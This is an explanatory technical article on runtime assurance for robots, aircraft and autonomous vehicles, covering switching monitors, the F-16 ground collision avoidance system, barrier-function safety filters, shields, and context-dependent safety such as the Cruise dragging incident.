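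But an error in the model matters more when the simulated manoeuvre is longer. If the robot's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, it needs 11 cm more than predicted to stop from 2 m/s, and 44 cm more from 4 m/s. The simulation also checks only separate points along the path. At 2 m/s, points 0.1 s apart are 20 cm apart, so the simulation could miss a narrow post between them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest smaller time steps or tighter limits to cover these gaps. When the model is uncertain, the decision module can simulate a whole set of possible paths and reject the command if any of them breaks a limit.

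### When to hand control back

An unlatched design returns control to the primary controller as soon as the switching condition clears. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or an operator's approval.

In the example, the vehicle starts braking at 0.5 s while its primary controller keeps commanding full acceleration. An unlatched decision module rejects this command at 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, with 0.875 m left, it allows the command because one more period of acceleration would bring h to exactly zero. The vehicle speeds up to 1 m/s, brakes again and stops just touching the obstacle. If the backup then keeps pushing backwards, as a spacecraft's thruster would, the vehicle moves back and forth over the last 25 cm every two seconds. A latched module keeps the backup in control until an operator intervenes, so the vehicle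 stops and stays 0.75 m from the obstacle.

This rapid switching, known as chattering, wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A common remedy is to leave a gap between the threshold for switching to the backup and the threshold for switching back, as supervisory controllers do to avoid rapid changes of mode. Latching also prevents chattering, but a robot that needs an operator's approval after every intervention will often block the aisle while it waits.

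### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines an implicit check with a latched return, and its primary controller is the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities occur when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground. Pilots lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented in cloud, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget their altitude.

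The system uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to continually project the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, rolling to wings level and then pulling 5g. It compares that path with a digital terrain map and starts the recovery if the path meets the terrain plus a buffer. It ends the recovery as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the ground.

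A simple altitude limit would work much less well. If an F-16 diving at 45° and 400 knots (206 m/s) pulls 5g, about 4g is left to curve its path upward, so it follows an arc with a radius of v²/(4g) ≈ 1,080 m. It loses about 320 m in the pull, plus another 146 m if it first takes a second to roll, for a total of roughly 460 m. In a 10° dive at the same speed, the same roll and pull lose only about 50 m. A limit set for the steep dive would therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary low flying. Earlier systems, unlike this one, didn't work from a calculated time to impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

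The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify in advance. Pilots trust it partly because the manoeuvre matches their own training. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres.

In the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, the student lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The student couldn't respond, and at about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. *Testers at Edwards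 meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the student's later visit to the squadron that had tested the system. A watchdog on the flight computers wouldn't have helped, since nothing in the account suggests that the computers had stopped working.

### A safeguard that pilots leave switched on

Auto GCAS's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make others do so.

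In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the researchers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. If the system acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain, it doesn't get in the pilot's way, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 310 m in that time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) also gives the 1.5-second figure for the decision, about twelve years earlier, to equip three types of Air Force fighter.

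Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and a low-flying mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The system must not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, because the recovery could be dangerous or unwanted. For example, a recovery based on bad navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore can't protect a pilot who passes out in one of these conditions.

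Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures over 103 flights in a test programme that ended in 2010. If each recovery were an independent trial, these results would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. They are weaker evidence about situations the test pilots didn't fly.

Published totals for aircraft saved differ. Lockheed Martin gives the highest figure for the F-16, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither source dates its count, but the laboratory's figure is later than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in its *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, where the latest save was in July 2020. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* cites a forecast, made before the system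 entered service, that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the fleet's life.

The total number of saves is harder to establish because sources disagree about the F-22 fighter, which has its own version of the system. In June 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled to 135° and dived at about 600 mph, and the system recovered the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* calls this the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter. According to EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard a warning and pulled up without any automatic recovery. The warning may well have saved the aircraft, but the case isn't evidence about switching to a backup controller.

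The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### When nobody has verified the backup

A roll and a pull make an unusually simple backup. For a group of aircraft on crossing paths, a good escape may require optimisation or a neural network, and then the backup is as hard to verify as the primary controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, handle this by checking each backup plan during operation instead of verifying the controller that produces it:

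1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's command and then leads to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the machine stays within its limits throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, this plan replaces the stored one.
4. If the plan fails the check, the decision module keeps the stored plan.
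5. The machine carries out the next command from whichever plan is now stored.

For the warehouse robot, a plan might be "follow the planner for one cycle, then brake to a stop". As long as each new plan passes, the robot never reaches the braking step. If the next plan fails, the backup controller crashes, or the simulation takes too long, the robot finishes the stored plan and brakes.

The safety proof is another induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof depends on the decision module, its model of the machine and the first plan, but not on the quality of either controller.

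This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps control throughout: its commands must always leave some way to reach safety, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Real backup controllers will sometimes miss a safe plan, and the decision module then overrides the primary controller unnecessarily.

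In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The researchers had deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting short their optimisation. The decision module fell back on a stored plan ten times, and every robot reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and steered all seven to safety using the plan from the previous step.

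The harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks from research on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had mainly considered encounters between two aircraft. The Black-Box Simplex decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
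|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary, while Black-Box Simplex let them stay closer to their direct paths. With 15 aircraft, they flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

Computing time could be a problem for real aircraft. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every 2 seconds. In that time, a single processor could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft but only about 7 seconds for each of 15, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without a faster simulator or several processors, a live system would often fall back on stored plans, which would be safe but might not get the aircraft to their destinations. For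 the seven robots, whose motion is much simpler, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

### Safe regions for the bend ahead

Another way to save computing time is to do most of the work in advance, then select the part that fits the current situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how the path bends, so a single region that is safe for every bend has to be small.

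The researchers divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they computed a safe region, the set of states from which a backup controller would bring the robot back without breaking the 1 m limit. This took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery. It accepts the primary controller's command only if the predicted state lies in the safe region for every one of those curvatures. On a gentle bend, the module can ignore the safe regions for sharp bends.

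The robot has two backup controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and generally recovers faster. The primary controller may act as long as either backup could rescue the robot, and a recovery can begin with the slow one and finish with the fast one. The primary controller gets control back only once the robot has returned to a small region around the path. In simulation, having both backups gave the primary controller slightly more freedom, letting the robot stray an average of 44 cm before a switch, compared with 41 cm with the slow backup alone.

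Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, checking took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and there is no proven upper limit on the checking time.

The physical tests changed how far ahead the robot had to predict. In an idealised simulation, looking one control period ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. They then repeated the fault on circular paths, first in a simulator with wheel slip and then on the robot itself:

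| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in the simulator with slip | Largest deviation on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only a look-ahead of 15 steps kept the physical robot within 1 m in every configuration. The longer look-ahead provides a buffer against what the model leaves out, such as slip and slow motors. But the researchers found its length by trial, so the evidence that the physical robot is safe comes more from these tests than from the proof. They suggest adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the model used in the advance computation.

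Finally, the researchers let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. Excluding the start and finish, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path on all three runs, and the backup controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second. This is encouraging, though three runs are few. The scheme also relies on a good estimate of the curvature. The researchers averaged over many waypoints to suppress noise, but averaging can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is, and the decision module would then use the wrong safe regions.

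### What a machine-checked proof requires

The timing example went wrong because of what happened between two checks. A NASA team built this delay into a general proof about the Simplex architecture. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, write the system as

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

In the formula, α is the primary controller, β is the backup controller, and M is the condition the monitor checks. If M is true, the primary controller runs until the next check, at most τ seconds later. If M is false, the backup runs. The star means this can repeat any number of times.

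Let S be the safety property, such as "no collision", and let G be a condition from which the backup can take over safely. The team used a theorem prover to show that S always holds if engineers can prove three things:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. From any state where S is true, the primary controller keeps S true until the next check, and at that point M or G is true.
3. From any state where G is true, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

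The late monitor in the timing example fails the second requirement. Its condition M was h ≥ 0, and G was the same because the backup could prevent a crash only from states where h ≥ 0. After 0.5 s of acceleration, h was −4, so neither M nor G held.

The proof treats the primary controller as a black box, but engineers need some limit on what it can do before the next check, such as a top speed, to prove the second requirement. To allow a return to the primary controller, they give the backup its own monitoring condition and prove that M is true whenever that condition fails.

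In one example, two drones fly towards each other at up to V each. The backup moves one of them sideways with acceleration A until they are a distance D apart, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. The primary controller may continue only while the gap between the drones is more than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 20 m, A = 2.5 m/s², V = 15 m/s and a check every 0.5 s, this is 20 + 30 × 4.5 = 155 m. Checking every second would add 15 m. The proof also requires the check interval τ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 4 seconds here. In a similar example, with one drone following another, the team discovered the need for such a limit only while working on the proof. The 155 m does not protect against an intruder that swerves, because the model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line.

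### What ASTM F3269 asks of each component

Aviation authorities normally want evidence that engineers developed safety-critical software to strict standards. Developers of a neural network may be unable to provide that evidence. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 to offer runtime assurance as another route to approval. The active edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, dates from November 2021. It includes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as a worked example.

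Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the 2021 edition, describe its components in a paper on the draft. The standard calls the primary controller a "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted components:

| Component | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Validate incoming data and check them for consistency before the other trusted components use them |
| Safety monitor | Continuously evaluate the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's behaviour or both, and choose a response |
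| Switch | Connect the source that the safety monitor has chosen |
| Recovery function | Produce commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state |

The trusted components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an unverified autopilot does a job that calls for the highest level, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need the highest level. The approach saves work because these components are simple and because the autopilot can be updated later with little new certification work. A person can act as the complex function, as the pilot does in Auto GCAS, or as a backup. In another of the standard's examples, the pilot is a second backup who can disconnect a learning autopilot.

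The standard also requires, for every condition in which the complex function may operate, a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's autopilot can fly in winds of up to 15 m/s, but its emergency landing program works only up to 10 m/s. Between 10 and 15 m/s, the monitor could detect a fault and switch to a backup that then loses control. The developers must either improve the landing program or forbid flights in winds above 10 m/s.

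## Runtime assurance that corrects commands

A safety filter changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires, whereas a switch gives the planner either full control or none. If the planner commands a robot to speed up near a wall, the filter might make the robot brake gently instead of as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering, and they note that the second edition of ASTM's standard allows for it.

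### The filter calculation

At every control step, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U, subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

- x is the current state, and u_des is the command the primary controller wants.
- U is the set of commands the machine can carry out, such as accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s².
- ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared distance between a candidate command u and the desired one.
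- h(x) is zero or positive inside the safe set, and ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h would change under u.
- α is a positive number that the designer chooses.

The solution is u_act, the command that goes to the motors. The condition lets h fall no faster than αh per second. Far from the boundary, h is large and almost any command meets the condition. At h = 0, h cannot fall at all, which is the requirement in Nagumo's theorem. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Engineers call h a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one command in U that meets the condition.

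For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² and ḣ = −2x₂(1 + u), so the condition becomes

u ≤ αh/(2x₂) − 1

Suppose the vehicle is 5 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, so x = (−5, 2) and h = 10 − 4 = 6. With α = 0.5, the highest acceleration allowed is 0.5 × 6/(2 × 2) − 1 = −0.25 m/s². If the primary controller asks for +1, the filter sends −0.25. A switching monitor that checks the next state every 0.5 s would still pass +1 here. The table compares the two at other distances, with the same speed and the same desired command:

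| Distance to obstacle | h | Command from the filter | Command from the switching monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 16 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 m | 12 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 5 m | 6 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 3 m | 2 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At h = 0, both methods allow only full braking. A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly. At 5 m, α = 1 would allow +0.5, and any α of 4/3 or more would allow the full +1.

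This calculation assumes that the filter updates continuously. For a controller that acts in steps, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ)h(current state)

with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25 and a step of 0.5 s, h must still be at least 4.5 at the next check, so the vehicle at 5 m may accelerate at no more than about −0.23 m/s². As λ approaches 1, the condition approaches the switching monitor's test, which only requires the next h not to be negative.

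For the condition to constrain the command u, the rate of change of h must depend directly on u. Distance to the obstacle alone would not meet this requirement, because its rate of change depends on the speed and not directly on the acceleration command. The h above meets it because it includes the speed. When h does not meet it, engineers use high-order control barrier functions, which involve differentiating h repeatedly until u appears.

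If engineers have no formula for the safe set, an implicit filter simulates a backup manoeuvre and imposes a condition on each simulated point. Hobbs and colleagues give a spacecraft example with a 3-second manoeuvre in steps of 0.05 s, giving 61 points. For each point, the filter has to calculate how a small change in the present state would shift that point. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes another option, the predictive safety filter, which plans a short safe trajectory at every step and so doesn't need a large safe set computed in advance.

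### Filtering compared with switching

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. Its speed could not exceed 10 m/s along any axis. Its speed also had to stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 4 m/s for each kilometre between the two spacecraft, so that it would slow down before docking. The primary controller did not account for either limit.

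All four designs kept the spacecraft within its limits. The explicit filter intervened early enough that the spacecraft never reached the boundary of the safe set, while the explicit switching design held the spacecraft on the boundary. The switching design based on simulated manoeuvres chattered.

The two methods also differ in how they handle several limits at once. The explicit switching design computed a separate correction for each broken limit. These corrections can conflict, so the designers had to rank the limits and gave priority to the one that depends on distance. A filter puts all the limits into one optimization problem and searches for a single command that meets them all.

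Filtering takes more computing than switching. The explicit filter took 3.25 times as long as explicit switching, switching with simulation took 11.31 times as long, and the filter with simulation took 13.33 times as long. Simulating a backup manoeuvre therefore added much more computing time than optimizing the command. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filters for physical tests and operational use where the computer can keep up, and switching where processing power is scarce. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that runtime assurance software, especially advanced filters, is difficult to develop by hand, and that the program's team built a software framework to help.

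### When no command satisfies every limit

For the vehicle and its single obstacle, the optimization always has a solution, because full braking meets the condition from every state in the safe set. With several limits, there may be no solution. Suppose the vehicle is again 5 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s, so it must brake at 0.25 m/s² or harder. A forklift is following closely, and a second barrier condition forbids braking harder than 0.1 m/s². The vehicle could easily meet either condition alone, but no command meets both, so the optimization has no solution.

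One remedy is to let the filter violate a condition but penalize the violation in the optimization. The penalty applies to a slack variable, which measures how far the command falls short of the condition. If the vehicle brakes at 0.1 m/s², h falls by 3.6 per second instead of the permitted 3. This violates the filter's condition, but with h at 6 the vehicle has not yet left the safe set. The same shortfall at h = 0 would make a collision unavoidable.

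*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that most designs that combine safety with stability use slack variables to relax either the stability condition alone or both conditions. Relaxing only the stability condition is safer, but doesn't help when two safety conditions conflict. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), such a conflict can arise only when the obstacle lies exactly along the quadcopter's line of thrust. One of the two conditions then has to be relaxed, but a suitable command immediately ends this alignment.

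Designers can also try to rule out conflicts in advance. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain sets of upper and lower limits are always compatible, but the proof lets commands be as large as necessary, and real motors and brakes have limits. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, address drones with limited acceleration. They define a margin that is positive when the conditions leave some room for a common command and negative when no such command exists. Before each step, their controller predicts the next margin for nine candidate commands. It picks the one closest to the desired command that keeps enough margin, or the one with the largest margin if none does, and then runs the usual filter. In their test case, the usual filter alone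 took the drones to a state where two conditions conflicted, and the new controller avoided that state. But the prediction covers only one step, so the controller could miss a conflict that takes longer to avoid.

If the filter still finds no solution, it can send the backup controller's command, as Llanes, Abate and Coogan do in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. Their filter computes a box containing every state that two drones could reach under the backup controller, given limited disturbances. It then corrects the primary controller's commands so that this box always ends up inside a known safe region. In a flight test, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same place, and the filter kept them apart. Computing the box took less than 5 milliseconds and the optimization less than 1, so the filter could run 100 times a second on the drones' own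 computers.

### Shields for discrete actions

Engineers use a shield when the primary controller must choose between actions that can't be blended, such as fetching another pallet or returning to the charger. They write a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements with words such as "always" and "until", and an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state of a simplified model. The shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

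Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of battery whenever it moves one cell or waits, and the rule is that it must never run out before reaching its charger. It is safe as long as it has at least as many units left as moves to the charger. With 5 units left and 4 moves to go, it can move closer (leaving 4 units and 3 moves) or wait (4 units and 4 moves). Moving away would leave it with 4 units and 5 moves to go, so the shield blocks that action even though the battery still has 5 units.

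*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. The shield doesn't depend on how the controller learns, and it improved learning in most of the experiments. It needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. If a heavy pallet doubles the battery power each move uses, the robot needs 8 units to get home from 4 moves away, but a shield that still assumes 1 unit per move would let it run out of power on the way.

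*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) connects shields with filters. Its method scores each action by how well the machine could still satisfy the rule afterwards. Actions that score zero or more pass, and a fallback controller overrides those with negative scores. The score plays the same role as h at the next state.

### Correcting events between clock ticks

A car with adaptive cruise control is a hybrid system because it moves continuously but receives discrete commands such as "accelerate" and "brake". A shield that acts only when a command arrives can act too late, because the car may cross a limit between two commands. Sarwar and colleagues built an enforcer for hybrid systems that can suppress or delay commands, and can insert new ones at any moment.

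In their example, a car must stay more than 10 m behind another that travels at a steady 50 km/h. It starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and its faulty controller sends one command per second. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 m. The enforcer divides the driving into modes with their own distance limits, and changes the commands as follows:

| Time | Gap | What the enforcer does |
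|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 98.9 m | Holds back "accelerate" because the gap is below 100 m |
| 1.29 s | 100 m | Releases the delayed command |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | Inserts "cruise" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 9 s | 79.2 m | Suppresses another "accelerate" |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | Inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the gap is 55.6 m and the car has slowed almost to the other car's speed. The enforcer is much stricter than the 10 m rule requires, though finer modes would make it interfere less. By the paper's formula for safe speed, a car 79 m behind could travel at about 32 m/s, but the enforcer stopped this one from accelerating at 19.4 m/s.

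The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, about 0.5% of the one-second interval between commands. For a controller that acts every 50 milliseconds, the same delay would take up about 9%. The measurement comes from one simulated scenario, and the average doesn't show how long the slowest response took. The method also works only for hybrid models simple enough for software to compute their reachable states. Like a filter, the enforcer must always have an acceptable action available, so Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable only if every allowed state has an action that leads to another allowed state.

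### Safe but stuck

A filter can prevent a collision but leave the robot permanently stuck. Suppose the warehouse robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar and its controller always heads straight for the goal. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into it. Here that is the whole command, so the robot stops and stays there.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in simulation. With the initial controller, robots from a range of starting points got stuck at the same spot on the obstacle's edge and never reached the goal. The researchers then trained the controller with the filter in place, and every robot they tested reached the goal. A sticking point probably remained, but it was unstable, so a slight nudge would free a robot that landed on it. For a linear controller and a single round obstacle,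 theory shows that such a point can't be eliminated.

Filters can also make a machine circle endlessly or drift away without limit, as happened in work cited by *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026). For linear systems, the paper proposes a primary controller that stays safe and reaches its target without ever triggering the filter. This works when engineers can design the primary controller mathematically, which they usually can't do for a large neural network.

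A stuck robot wouldn't trigger any of the checks on heartbeats, modes or distances, so the supervisory controller needs a separate progress timer. This timer might call an operator if the robot has come no closer to its goal for 60 seconds.

Designers can also make the filter less cautious where caution isn't needed. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a family of filters, ranging from permissive to conservative, to vary the caution with confidence. Its basic filter calculates how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and mixes some braking into the command when that room gets too small. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries many random command sequences and limits needless interventions. It overrides a command only if a random sequence would have at most a small chance ε of keeping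 the machine safe afterwards. It could still miss a safe escape route that few random sequences would find, such as a narrow gap.

Sometimes stopping is the right response. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a learned filter, which can become unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, the robot halted when the filter could no longer keep its uncertainty below a threshold. The paper recommends that a robot then ask a person for help.

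### When the filter hides a bad controller

A filter can also work so well that nobody notices how poor the primary controller is. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers by trial and error, with and without runtime assurance, and then tested them with it on and off. These are some of their results for spacecraft docking, all with a switching design:

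| Task and training | Docked with runtime assurance on | Docked with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty for interventions | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

In the top row, most of the success depended on the safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues found that this dependence develops only sometimes, partly by chance, and is less likely if the controller loses points whenever the safeguard intervenes. The penalty didn't remove the dependence in the two-dimensional task. They also found that explicit switching trained independent controllers better than filtering did. They suggest that a switch lets the controller explore more on its own because the switch steps in later.

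Training a controller with its filter can keep a robot from getting stuck, but it can also make the controller depend on the filter. Testing the trained controller in simulation with the filter off would reveal this dependence. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) includes such a test. It also compares how often the controller breaks a limit before and after filtering, and gives the controller an "intervention budget" during training to discourage reliance on the filter.

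During operation, the best evidence is a log of how often and how strongly the filter acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording both the proposed and the executed command. In the example at 5 m, these are +1 and −0.25, a correction of 1.25 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues suggest tracking the number of interventions, the size of the corrections and whether they happen near the boundary, as they should. The F-16's ground collision system must record data about every automatic recovery.

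Such counts can reveal problems that accident figures miss. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the runtime assurance acted on 80.6% of steps, so the learned controller was in charge only about a fifth of the time. If a software update raises the warehouse robot's share of corrected commands from 2% to 15%, the planner has probably got worse, even if the robot hasn't hit anything.

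A low count of corrections is harder to interpret, because the filter corrects nothing both when the planner is good and when the state estimate is missing an obstacle, such as the forklift's forks below the laser.

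## Whether an action is safe in its context

Switches and filters keep a machine inside a boundary that engineers calculated from assumptions about the floor, the load and the people nearby. If those assumptions are wrong, the machine can stay inside the boundary and still be unsafe. We can state this exactly by letting the safe set depend on the context.

Let c stand for every fact that affects which states are safe but isn't part of the machine's own state. For the warehouse robot, c includes the grip of the floor, the weight of the pallet, where people are and which rules are in force. Write S(c) for the true safe set in that context. The monitor has only an estimate ĉ, so it enforces S(ĉ). Its guarantee can hold only if every state it allows is truly safe:

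S(ĉ) ⊆ S(c)

The guarantee fails if S(ĉ) contains states outside S(c), because the monitor will let the machine enter them.

The stopping rule requires 1.3 m at full speed on a dry floor. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s². The robot then needs 0.3 m to react and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to brake, or 2.3 m in total, but the monitor still requires only 1.3 m. Every distance between 1.3 and 2.3 m is therefore in the enforced set but outside the true one. If the robot starts to react 1.3 m from a pallet, it hits the pallet at √(4 − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the dry and wet stopping distances are about 14 and 20 cm, so the same mistake about the floor matters much less, which is a good reason to slow down when the context is in doubt.

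The opposite mistake, assuming a wet floor when it is dry, only makes the robot keep an extra metre of clearance. Designers can therefore list the plausible contexts and allow only states that are safe in all of them. If the braking deceleration could be anywhere from 1 to 2 m/s², they write the rule for 1 m/s². This works when the contexts differ in one number. But if one plausible context requires the robot to stay where it is and another requires it to leave, there may be no state that is safe in both.

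An estimate can also be correct now and wrong a moment later, so the relevant context includes the floor the robot will brake on. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the pallet at full speed, and the floor is dry for the first 0.5 m and wet after that. The monitor correctly estimates that the floor under the wheels is dry and calculates that 1.5 m is more than enough to stop. The robot travels 0.3 m before braking, brakes for 0.2 m on dry floor and 1 m on wet floor, and hits the pallet at about 1.1 m/s.

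### A correct stop in front of a fire exit

Suppose instead a box falls into the robot's path. The robot brakes in time and stops 20 cm from the box, in front of a fire exit. It now needs no stopping distance, and runtime assurance usually treats standing still as a state in which a ground robot can safely remain. Then the fire alarm goes off. The robot's state hasn't changed, but in this new context it is blocking people's way out.

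No distance rule captures this hazard. A longer stopping distance would only have changed where the robot stopped, perhaps to another exit. A better floor sensor wouldn't help either, because the rule has no term for exits. On the wet floor, the rule did have a term for braking, but its value was wrong.

Engineers could mark the exits on the robot's map and forbid it to stop there, but stopping is also the robot's backup action. If the exit zone is 3 m long and the robot is 1 m long, the robot has to travel 4 m to get completely across, which takes 2 seconds at full speed. If a person steps in front of it during that time, it has to stop in the exit zone or hit them. The designers have to put the person's safety first, and the supervisory controller has to move the robot out of the way afterwards.

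### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph.

Cruise's recall filing of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles, attributes the car's second movement to its collision detection software, which mistook the crash for a side impact and pulled the car out of traffic. Pulling over is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable state a vehicle enters when it can't continue its trip. After a minor side impact, this is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here a person was under the car, so the only safe action was to stay still.

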